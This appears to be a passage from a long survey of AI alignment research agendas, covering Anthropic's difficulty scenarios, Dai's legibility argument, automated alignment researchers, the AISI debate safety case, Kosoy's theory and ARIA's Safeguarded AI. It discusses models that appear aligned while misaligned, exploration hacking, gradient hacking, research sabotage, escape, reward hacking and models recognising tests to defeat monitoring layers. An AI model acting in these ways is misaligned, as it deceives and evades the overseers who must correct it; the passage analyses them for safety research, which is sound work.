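Rice compares precise specification and prediction to the logical quantifiers "there exists" and "for all". Precise specification requires that people can understand and predict at least one advanced system well enough, while prediction requires that they can do so for every advanced system.

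The replies to Rice's post confirmed the difficulty. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that deconfusion and precise specification were roughly right, and that nobody could develop a theory of arbitrary agents in time. John Wentworth said such a theory was his main goal and he expected it to be achievable, but HRAD would be the top priority even without it. Vanessa Kosoy thought the goal too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable. She preferred to sort the research by the strength of the guarantee it could offer, from a proof that a practical algorithm is aligned down to a set of rigorous models of how it could fail.

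Shah, the best-known critic, objected that HRAD was too far removed from the systems people would build. Researchers would have to draw conclusions about machine learning from a theory of agents, and then draw conclusions about AGI from those, and he thought only a mathematically exact theory could support both steps. He was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans, which concern the final system directly. Ngo welcomed clearer concepts but expected them to come more from cognitive science than from mathematics and logic. He added that he had more than once criticised HRAD and later found that he had missed the point that mattered to its researchers.

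An experiment that showed intelligence to be more like fitness than momentum would therefore have changed fewer minds than the debate's name would lead one to expect. Bensinger could have kept his case for deconfusion, and Ngo would still have preferred cognitive science. One participant in the debate later wrote that the supposed crux was not theirs, and that others who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. Before anyone runs a study, people can check with little effort whether its result would change minds by asking each side what it would do differently after each possible result. Here, asking would have shown that the sides needed to agree on what HRAD was for before any result could count against it.

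### Planning by scenario

When an uncertainty is too large to settle soon, a team can describe several scenarios and decide what it would do in each. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) did this with three scenarios for how difficult alignment might be.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The main dangers would then be misuse and economic disruption, and Anthropic might shift its efforts towards helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to find the risks and spread safe training methods, relying on improvements to existing techniques if the problem was moderately easy and on interpretability if it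 was moderately hard. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios. It said it wanted to do the most good in the intermediate scenario, where safety research is most likely to matter, and made finding out which scenario is true one of its top priorities. This value-of-information reasoning also shaped its choice of projects. Anthropic expected that its methods other than interpretability might one day produce models that passed even very hard alignment tests. That result would fit both a very optimistic scenario, in which the models are aligned, and one of the most pessimistic, in which they have learned to appear aligned. The company thought telling these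 apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, and this was a large part of its case for making such a risky bet on interpretability.

Anthropic also said in the plan that, because signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, it should always act as if it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. That rule is hard to reconcile with building ever more capable models. Anthropic answered that many safety problems and methods can only be studied on the largest models, and admitted that building them involved a difficult trade-off.

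In 2026 the statement is still on Anthropic's website, but the company now sets out its detailed plans in other documents. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and its *Previous goals* archive records what happened to them. In February 2026, for example, the company aimed to have "world-class internal red-teaming" (attacks by its own staff on its safeguards) by January 2027, and it marked the goal as completed in October. Outsiders can check these goals far more easily than the scenarios of 2023. But they can't learn from a list of goals by department what the company would do differently if alignment turned out to be much harder than it hopes.

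Knowing which scenario holds loses most of its value if Anthropic would carry on regardless, because the biggest change of course in its 2023 plan comes in the pessimistic scenario. In 2023 the company said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capabilities only if it could meet safety standards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the 2026 version of the company's policy as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releases, and points out that the roadmap contains "public goals" which Anthropic does not treat as commitments.

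People at the company have since updated the scenarios. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal document. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which alignment might be as hard as building the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving the P versus NP problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks that current models are fairly well aligned, but that this is only weak evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo, because most of the reasons for expecting difficulty have not come up yet.

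In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He has since lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent, because larger models still behave like predictors and not like agents with goals. He gave 10 to 15 per cent to the danger that later training would bring out a misaligned personality. Models have since shown such personalities, but only ones that people could easily detect. His largest figure, 20 to 25 per cent, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which rewards a model for gaining resources and influence. He thinks developers have barely begun to do this, so the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence about the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, reports no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the company's models and some misalignment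 in particular contexts. By Hubinger's reasoning, this is good news about those models but only weak evidence about what training on long tasks would produce.

The difficulty of alignment is only one of the uncertainties. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that even in the easiest scenario, people would probably still die unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. Someone who accepts this would give less priority to finding out how hard alignment is and more to finding out whether companies will use the methods they already have.

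### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving a safety problem can do harm, whereas most rankings assume it is at worst a waste of time. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow the release while it is still unsolved.

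Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason for leaders to delay powerful AI. That leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, so the work has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this side effect. Making one legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then hold back until it is solved. Once a problem becomes legible, the people who made it so should move on to another illegible one.

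To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a company will release a system as soon as it has solved a legible problem, which will take ten years, or six with outside help. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that someone solves a second problem that the company does not recognise. The chance of solving the second problem before release is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, without help and 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent, with it. The helpers have therefore made things worse if the second problem is serious enough. But if the company will release the system in year eight whatever happens, the chance is 34 per cent either way, and with help the company solves the legible problem two years before release.

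One reader called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it. Companies have unsolved alignment problems and have not stopped, and the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Dai replied to a similar objection that people can replace "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to gate deployment" and keep the conclusion. With that change the argument still holds, but it covers fewer problems. His examples of problems that do delay a release include a model that helps with terrorism on request. If few other problems do, his criticism doesn't apply to most safety research.

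Wentworth accepted the conclusion for a different reason. He distrusts arguments that a good thing is bad because of how others will react to it. He worries more that progress on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. Dai answered that the case against capability research also depends partly on others reacting badly, by releasing a system before it is safe.

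Dai himself offered a counterargument, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Solving a less legible problem, such as overseeing systems more capable than people, may require solving a more legible one first, so researchers have to align current models to gain the knowledge they need. Dai questioned how strong this dependency is and asked whether even less legible problems would be safer to work on. Others pointed out that legibility is a matter of degree, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to make people understand it.

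The most useful reply came from a reader who thought many safety researchers already followed this logic. The reader said they also look for problems that companies have overlooked, but disagree with Dai about which problems those are. Dai thinks technical safety work is mostly legible already and philosophical problems are not. The researchers think many technical problems are still obscure to executives but will become obvious as AI grows more capable, so it is best to have solutions ready. The main question is then whether a given problem will become obvious by itself before it does serious harm. One can check this for past problems by comparing when researchers first described each one with when companies began to delay releases over it.

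Dai is right that whether a project helps or harms can depend on what decision-makers know, and a theory of change should account for that. But this is a poor reason to abandon legible problems in general, because the evidence that companies would wait for solutions is weak. Another reader pointed out a risk in favouring obscure problems, which is that they are sometimes obscure because they are unimportant. Dai was at first reluctant to give examples, because most readers would not recognise them as real problems. He later published a list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, which includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and whether AI will be competent at philosophy. He doubted that the relevant people would come to understand all of these problems, but suggested one source of hope, that future AI advisers might.

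### Leaving work to automated researchers

If AI systems will soon do research faster and more cheaply than people, it may be best to postpone work on many questions. Soares and Fallenstein left some topics to future machines in 2014. OpenAI's Superalignment team later planned to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the remaining alignment problems, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In his post *The Checklist*, Bowman likewise expects that if adequate safeguards for superhuman models exist in time, they will probably have come from a surge of AI-accelerated safety research.

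By 2026 there was direct evidence that AI could do some of this work. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ways to fix the model's failures. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. It used just over 2,000 training examples, which made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure. This result is a reason to reconsider plans to spend years developing similar fixes by hand.

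The experiment provides much less evidence about problems that nobody can score. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people will be the crucial problem, and that nobody has seen how well current methods will work on it.

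Hubinger thinks automating alignment research is a very good plan, but gives four reasons for people to work on the hardest parts themselves in the meantime. Automation will come gradually, so people will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. The automated researcher must be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on them won't know what to build the researcher for or how to judge its results. And if companies are racing, there may not be enough time to leave everything to the end.

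The second reason is the strongest, because no increase in speed can remove it. If developers need a solution before they can trust the automated researcher, they can't safely get the solution from that researcher. The third is more a matter of degree, since a small group could keep enough expertise to give instructions and check results. Together they suggest that people should first delegate work whose results they can check easily, and keep working on the methods of checking themselves. The lie detector in the imaginary institute is one such method. Its staff could let an AI system tune the detector, but they would not want to rely on that system to confirm that it works.

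The same disagreement came up in the replies to Dai. One reader proposed that people could put off most of the philosophical problems until after AGI, as long as the AGI accepts correction. Another argued that many of these problems matter only at extremely high levels of capability, so aligned superintelligent systems will have to solve them anyway. Dai worries that an AI system might be good at engineering and bad at philosophy, and that its users might not be able to tell that its philosophy is bad. He lists philosophical competence among the things AI would need in order to help with safety research at all.

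Researchers could get some evidence about how far to trust automated researchers before they have to rely on them. Hubinger wants more work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned in known ways. A team could give an automated researcher such a model, withhold the kind of test scores that guided Sonnet, and see whether it finds the fault and reports honestly how sure it is. If it failed, that would be a reason to keep more people on the hard problems now. Success would justify delegating somewhat more, but only for faults that researchers already understand.

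## Deriving research problems from the result required

Before a company relies on an automated researcher, somebody should be able to argue that doing so is safe. A team can write that argument years in advance, starting with the conclusion, and treat every step it can't yet support as a research problem. The steps are claims that must together imply the conclusion, whereas in ordinary backward planning they are actions people must take before an outcome can happen. Few agendas are more coherent than one built this way, because each project aims to fill a gap that would otherwise make the argument fail.

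### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) did this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in the paper.

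People could not reliably grade such papers, so the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and training rewards the one a judge picks as the winner. To save effort, the debaters split the question into subclaims and follow only one branch, so the judge rules on one small step at the end. The version Buhl and colleagues had in mind is called prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, breaks her argument into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate further, looking for one whose probability Bob got wrong.

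The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. While the company uses the agent, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

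For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues need a proof that models with realistic computing power could play the equilibrium. They also need evidence that training would find it, but so far they have only weak evidence. Algorithms can quickly solve simpler games whose strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies do not fit in one. They expect the main obstacle to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. They also do not know how to rule out exploration hacking. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not exploration hacking.

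The second claim is hard to test because nobody has a list of right answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would expand every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge assess them all. M would take far too much computation to run, but they think its answers would mostly be true. Debate could still give a different answer from M because of an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. M could also be wrong, since judges may share a bias or a debater may use a word in different senses in different subclaims. The argument also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the conclusion, and the evidence box for this requirement is also blank.

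To support the third claim, the company keeps training the agent while it is in use, using debates about its answers and actions. This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few mistakes can do only a little damage before the next round of training.

The fourth claim depends on the number of bad actions an agent takes. Buhl and colleagues assume sabotage requires at least Z of them, and they treat every error as if it were the worst possible. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1 per cent and Z is 50. The agent would take 10 bad actions in an average run, too few for sabotage. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took only bad actions in the hundredth would also have an error rate of 1 per cent. The limit therefore protects the company only if retraining interrupts a bad run before its fiftieth bad action and separate runs cannot coordinate.

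Buhl and colleagues say plainly that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They wrote it to find out what was missing.

### From gaps to grants

AISI then offered to fund work on some of the missing pieces through its Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of the project's research agenda, cites the safety case in several of its questions.

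| Part of the safety case | What is missing | Question for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Evidence that training has not stopped at a merely local equilibrium | Can learning theory detect whether a model is at a local minimum? |
| Claim 3 | A limit on single errors, since continued training limits only the average | Can developers keep the error rate at ε during use? |
| Claim 4 | A limit on what the remaining errors can do | Can developers restrict what a system is able to do in those cases? |
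| Extension to high-stakes settings | Protection when one error could be disastrous | Can training-like methods improve candidate actions before the system acts? |

The same page includes questions about why layer normalisation works so well and what momentum does in modern training methods, which would be worth answering even if debate failed. One of the two priorities in AISI's *The Alignment Project* is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which does not require the systems to be aligned. The fund is a portfolio that includes the debate agenda.

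In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. AISI reports that the 2025 round offered £50,000 to £1 million per grant.

### What has been solved since

The largest advance concerns obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computation comparable to hers, even when neither can find the flaw in her argument. He gives her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot show which one he has underrated. The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a true argument if it is too delicate, or unstable. Instability therefore limits how often the method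 is useful, but it does not make false answers win.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three theorists from Berkeley and Austin found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version. The new definition limits the effect of changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which the Alignment Project supported, does without the second debater. It presents proofs in which one untrusted AI system convinces a weak checker that the result of a computation is correct. The computation may consult an oracle, a black box that stands for something like human judgement. No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every one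 of the oracle's answers, the checker has to verify them all. The paper therefore considers robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change.

Spot checks work well when a result is robust to a few false answers. If changing the result would require falsifying more than 5 per cent of the answers, and someone has done so, a checker who samples 60 at random has a chance below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, of missing every false one. The mathematician at the imaginary institute wanted a result of roughly this kind. The harder part, which takes up most of the paper, is ensuring that the AI system cannot change its answers to suit the questions it receives.

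Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to do that in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The checker restores the AI system to a saved state before each question, so the system's answer cannot depend on the other questions. In a small test that used a handwritten-digit classifier as the oracle, the checker made about 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the checker does not reset, as an agent with access to outside storage might.

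With these proofs, a model that held back during training might fail to prove a true answer, but it could rarely get a false one accepted. If a company used only answers that came with such a proof, it would need the safety case's first claim mainly to show that the model was useful. But somebody would first have to express a question such as "Is this paper sound?" as an exact computation built from small judgements, and the proof would not correct a bias that all the judges shared.

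Exploration hacking and the training of real models remain the weakest parts. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, and others from AISI's alignment team joined members of the research group Timaeus to found a nonprofit, Resolution. Its founders write that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them. They plan to use learning theory to study whether training can reach them, as one of several bets, each of which could fail.

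### Kosoy's theory of agents

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from a more demanding conclusion. She wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that is good enough to propose ways of aligning them with high confidence. The theorems she has in mind are mostly limits on regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. For an agent with policy π in an environment μ, with utility U,

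regret = max over π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − E[U | π, μ].

If U represents what the user wants, a proof of low regret shows that the agent will do nearly as well for the user as any agent could. Existing theorems of this sort assume conditions that a powerful agent in the real world would not meet, and Kosoy derives a subproblem from each one.

Many theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is impossible because the world contains the agent and is bigger than it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this case. The agent uses sets of probability distributions and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable member of a set. For example, an agent that knows every odd-numbered digit in a sequence is 0, but knows nothing about the even ones, can use what it knows without inventing probabilities for the rest.

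Another assumption is that every mistake can be undone, so the agent can learn by trying everything. In the real world, such an agent would eventually do something irreversible. One of Kosoy's early answers was to let the agent hand control to a human adviser when it is unsure. She proved regret bounds for this approach, provided the adviser avoids irreversible mistakes.

Computational limits raise two more subproblems, both also on AISI's list. An ideal learner that prefers simple hypotheses is impossible to compute, so researchers need a language for hypotheses in which planning takes a feasible amount of time. They also need a theory of agents that can run programs as part of their own thinking.

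The last gap is U. In Kosoy's proposal, physicalist superimitation, the AI system would work out which computations the physical world is running, identify its user among them, infer what that user wants and pursue it. She considers the plan much more detailed than a general intention to learn human values, but still not detailed enough to build.

These subproblems depend on one another as closely as any in the field. For example, a definition of the user's goals is little use to an agent that cannot learn in a world bigger than itself. The drawback is that most of the theory has to be worked out before any of it can make people safer.

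### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, tried to derive a programme from a result that engineers could demonstrate within a few years. In this approach, called guaranteed-safe AI, an AI system comes with a proof, relative to a mathematical model of its surroundings, that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" to produce such proofs. One AI component would first help experts model the relevant part of the world and specify what counts as harm. A second would then search for a proof that a controller, such as one that balances a power grid, met the specification. A third would train the controller to be easy to verify. People would have to audit the model of the world carefully, because an error there would make the proof irrelevant.

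Each part of the programme was an answer to a particular objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Renamed "Tooling" and expanded |
| Machine learning: controllers that people can verify | Such systems could not compete economically | Cancelled, with its £18 million moved to tooling |
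| Applications: use by real organisations | Everyone would use ordinary AI instead | Redirected, initially to cybersecurity |

The proofs in the second area needed the languages from the first, and the applications were supposed to show the whole gatekeeper working. Dalrymple thought success in any one area would be valuable, but that only success in all three would reveal a viable path to safe transformative AI. He hoped governments would then agree to use frontier AI only inside such systems. For them to agree, the world would have to believe that the approach could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years, and would meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

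The plan changed within two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the capabilities that the second area was meant to fund. He told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants, and ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop, which they did.

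The applications changed for a different reason. The original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress has falsified this hypothesis. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants fleets of AI agents to produce software and control systems with proofs of correctness, so that society is harder to harm.

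The tools stayed in the programme because both plans need them, but they now support a weaker conclusion. The programme could succeed completely while companies still sold powerful general-purpose models with no gatekeeper. Ammann also lists as an open question how much the work depends on AI systems already being aligned and reliable.

### Theory first, or one advance at a time

Kosoy contrasts two strategies for the field. In the conservative strategy, people stop other work on AI capabilities as far as possible and develop the theory until it supports a plan with high confidence. They then test it in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong, and return to the theory when a test fails. In the incrementalist strategy, developers find a new capability, align the resulting system, check it with experiments and interpretability tools, and repeat. In both cases, people hope to eventually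 deploy an AI system that protects the world from unaligned AI.

Kosoy prefers the conservative strategy because it takes no unnecessary risks. Her best argument is that an AI system might cooperate only while people have power over it. Such a system would pass every test as its capabilities grew, even if they grew smoothly, and a developer who relied on those tests would discover the problem too late. METR has found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes this worry more practical than it once was. Kosoy also points out that incrementalists spread dangerous knowledge as they work, whereas other people usually need several more steps to turn a theorem into a dangerous system.

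The case for incrementalism is that it deals with the systems companies are building and doesn't require the rest of the world to wait. Researchers can discover problems that no theorist predicted, and correct them while the systems are still weak. If progress is roughly continuous, as Google DeepMind assumes, what they learn from one generation of systems should mostly apply to the next. Kosoy accepts that the conservative strategy fails if someone else builds unaligned transformative AI first, and that the theory has a long way to go. Nobody has stopped the competing research, and ARIA's experience shows how quickly it can overtake even a well-funded mathematical programme.

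With little prospect of a halt, the conservative strategy can't be the field's only plan. The criticisms behind it still apply to the other strategy, and Resolution is attempting a compromise. Its founders want to prove guarantees for idealised training and then move real training as close as possible to that ideal. They don't expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves.

### An older checklist

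A derivation can be valid and still leave something out, so it helps to compare it with a list that someone made for another purpose. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger judged each proposal by four criteria:

- Outer alignment: would a model that did perfectly on the training objective be aligned?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that actually pursues that objective?
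- Training competitiveness: can developers afford to train AI this way when their rivals do not?
- Performance competitiveness: is the finished system as useful as its rivals?

The debate safety case covers outer alignment in its second claim and much of inner alignment in its first. It barely addresses competitiveness. The company has to debate every answer and action, retrain continually and run further debates on each paper, and Buhl and colleagues do not estimate the cost. Hubinger's list has no separate item for the third and fourth claims, about how the system changes during use and how much harm its errors can do. In 2021 he moved on to a more general scheme, in which developers state what kind of model they want and why their training should produce it.

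### Soares and the hard bits

Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, reviewed a series of current proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) and argued that most would not help with a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He expects this to happen and thinks it would break many of the properties that had kept the system safe. In the preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that working out how to aim an AGI at all looked harder than deciding where to aim it, and that almost nobody was working on the most central obstacles.

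One of Soares's targets was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem posed by Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, in which researchers would train a "reporter" to answer questions truthfully about what a model knows. Soares expected the reporter to fail just as the model's abilities took off. Christiano replied that this seemed to amount to saying that people might not solve ELK, since the problem already requires the reporter to handle knowledge that a model gains by some route other than ordinary training. He found Soares's arguments about why alignment is hard too vague to engage with, and accepted that Soares could fairly say the same of the centre's hopes for a solution. On concreteness, he said he was trying to produce actual algorithms and spent much of his time looking for reasons they would fail.

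Christiano has the stronger argument about ELK, because a problem that includes the difficult case does not avoid it, though including that case does not show that anyone is making progress on it. Soares's complaint has more force against the debate safety case, which Buhl and colleagues restrict to systems that are not extremely superhuman. They use this restriction to set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. They justify the restriction by the hope that early systems in careful, low-stakes conditions could do the alignment research needed for later ones. That hope would fail if the sharp left turn came first, but the restricted case could be very valuable if abilities grow more gradually.

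### When the first statement is wrong

A flaw in the first statement of a problem can carry through to the research problems derived from it. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. An agent could meet that definition by writing a paper in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is false. They know this and list the step from honesty to alignment among their open problems, but a researcher who works only on the error rate could succeed completely without addressing that step.

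The safety case also needs claims that nothing is missing. For example, Buhl and colleagues divide the danger into sabotaged research, malicious code and the agent's escape, and develop only the first in detail. They rely on expert threat modelling to show that the division is complete. Such claims are hard to turn into research problems because nobody can assign a team to a danger that hasn't been identified.

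Safety engineers in older industries partly remedy this by starting with hazards and revisiting them throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for borrowing the term "safety case" and much of the idea without this practice, and for concentrating on justifying systems that developers have already built. The criticism is only partly fair to the debate case, which includes training and continued checks during use. But the debate case's list of hazards is short, and a company would need to extend it as the agent's abilities and uses changed.

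Mathematical precision helps people find some mistakes but not others. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability wrongly, other theorists could find the error by checking the proof. Checking a proof won't reveal that it is a mistake to define "honest" as "correct", because the proof can be valid under that definition. To find that kind of error, someone has to imagine a company for which all four claims are true and ask how it could still come to harm.

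## Problem lists, surveys and consensus statements

Many documents called research agendas are lists of problems that seem important, sorted under headings, rather than problems derived from a required result. They differ in how much reasoning connects the problems, and in whether a funder who could pay for work on only half the problems would know which half to choose.

### Two early lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems that could lead to accidents, using a cleaning robot as its main example. A robot rewarded for a tidy office might knock over a vase in its hurry (a negative side effect) or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owner can't check everything it throws away, so it must learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop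 into an electrical socket (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" links its five problems by tracing each to a source of accidents. Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer chose the wrong objective. Oversight is hard because a good objective may be impractical to evaluate often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is right, because the system is still learning or its surroundings have changed. But the paper's diagnosis doesn't rank the problems, and a researcher can work on one without following progress on the others. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that people could start experimenting on immediately, and left misuse, fairness and policy to others.

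*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), published by Andrew Critch and David Krueger in 2020, examines 29 research directions for their possible benefit to human survival. The directions are linked by a concern about AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as people have and that nobody could stop once it was in use. Critch and Krueger illustrate each direction with a scenario and describe how progress on it might do harm. They say they are not arguing for any ranking of the directions.

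### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) tries to represent the views of far more people. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, based a draft on the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and at least 13 other frameworks. They sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors, who took part as individuals, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, government institutes, and universities in China and the United States.

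A second meeting, in May 2026, brought together people from 13 countries and produced a new edition, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as the American companies. Both editions describe a process of feedback and revision. Neither mentions a vote or a record of dissent, so a reader can't tell how strongly the participants support any one item.

The 2025 edition sorts research by how people would use it:

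- Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

This structure follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, which uses several imperfect safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It suits a group whose members hold different beliefs, because someone who doubts that developers can align a model has more reason to want monitoring.

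Defence in depth is the closest the consensus comes to a theory of change, and it depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose each of the three layers misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, only one case in a thousand will get past all three. But suppose that in 5 per cent of cases the model can detect that it is being watched and can defeat every layer. Then at least 5 per cent will get through, and adding another layer with the same weakness won't help. A funder would need to know which layers share a weakness, and the headings don't show this.

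The 2025 edition treated societal resilience as a subsection of control. The 2026 edition makes it a fourth area, covering incident response, monitoring of AI systems across society, and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. It argues that growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention alone is not enough. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove, were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Society therefore has to prepare for some misuse, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The addition also fits the layers argument, since DNA screening can still work when a developer's own safeguards have failed.

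The new edition mostly justifies its priorities by recent events. Cyber capabilities rose sharply, so researchers should build harder tests of them and tools that favour defenders. Models began to recognise evaluations, so researchers need tests that still work when this happens. Readers can check whether each event occurred, which is an advantage over priorities based on theory. However, dangers that have not yet caused incidents may get less attention than those already in the news.

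A note for policymakers presents about 35 research directions, in seven areas from biological weapons to mental health, as those experts judge most urgent. It doesn't rank the areas. The closest thing to a rule for choosing among them is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share with little harm to their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Examples are risk thresholds and verification methods. This rule favours work that countries and companies can cooperate on, which may not be the work that lowers risk most.

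The consensus is weakest on how research results get put into use. The 2026 edition states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to adopt them. On sexual abuse imagery, it describes the science as fairly mature and names standardisation and adoption as the main constraints. If this is right, another detection method would probably help less than a way to get companies to use the existing ones. But both editions exclude policy research, so neither lists this as a research problem.

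### Lists that rank their items

A funder has a limited budget, so it has to rank research areas itself. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals starred the funder's favourite areas and set a high bar for a few others, which gave applicants much more guidance on what to leave out than the consensus does. But the list favoured areas the grant evaluators knew, so its ranking partly reflects the expertise of one funder's staff and may suit others less well.

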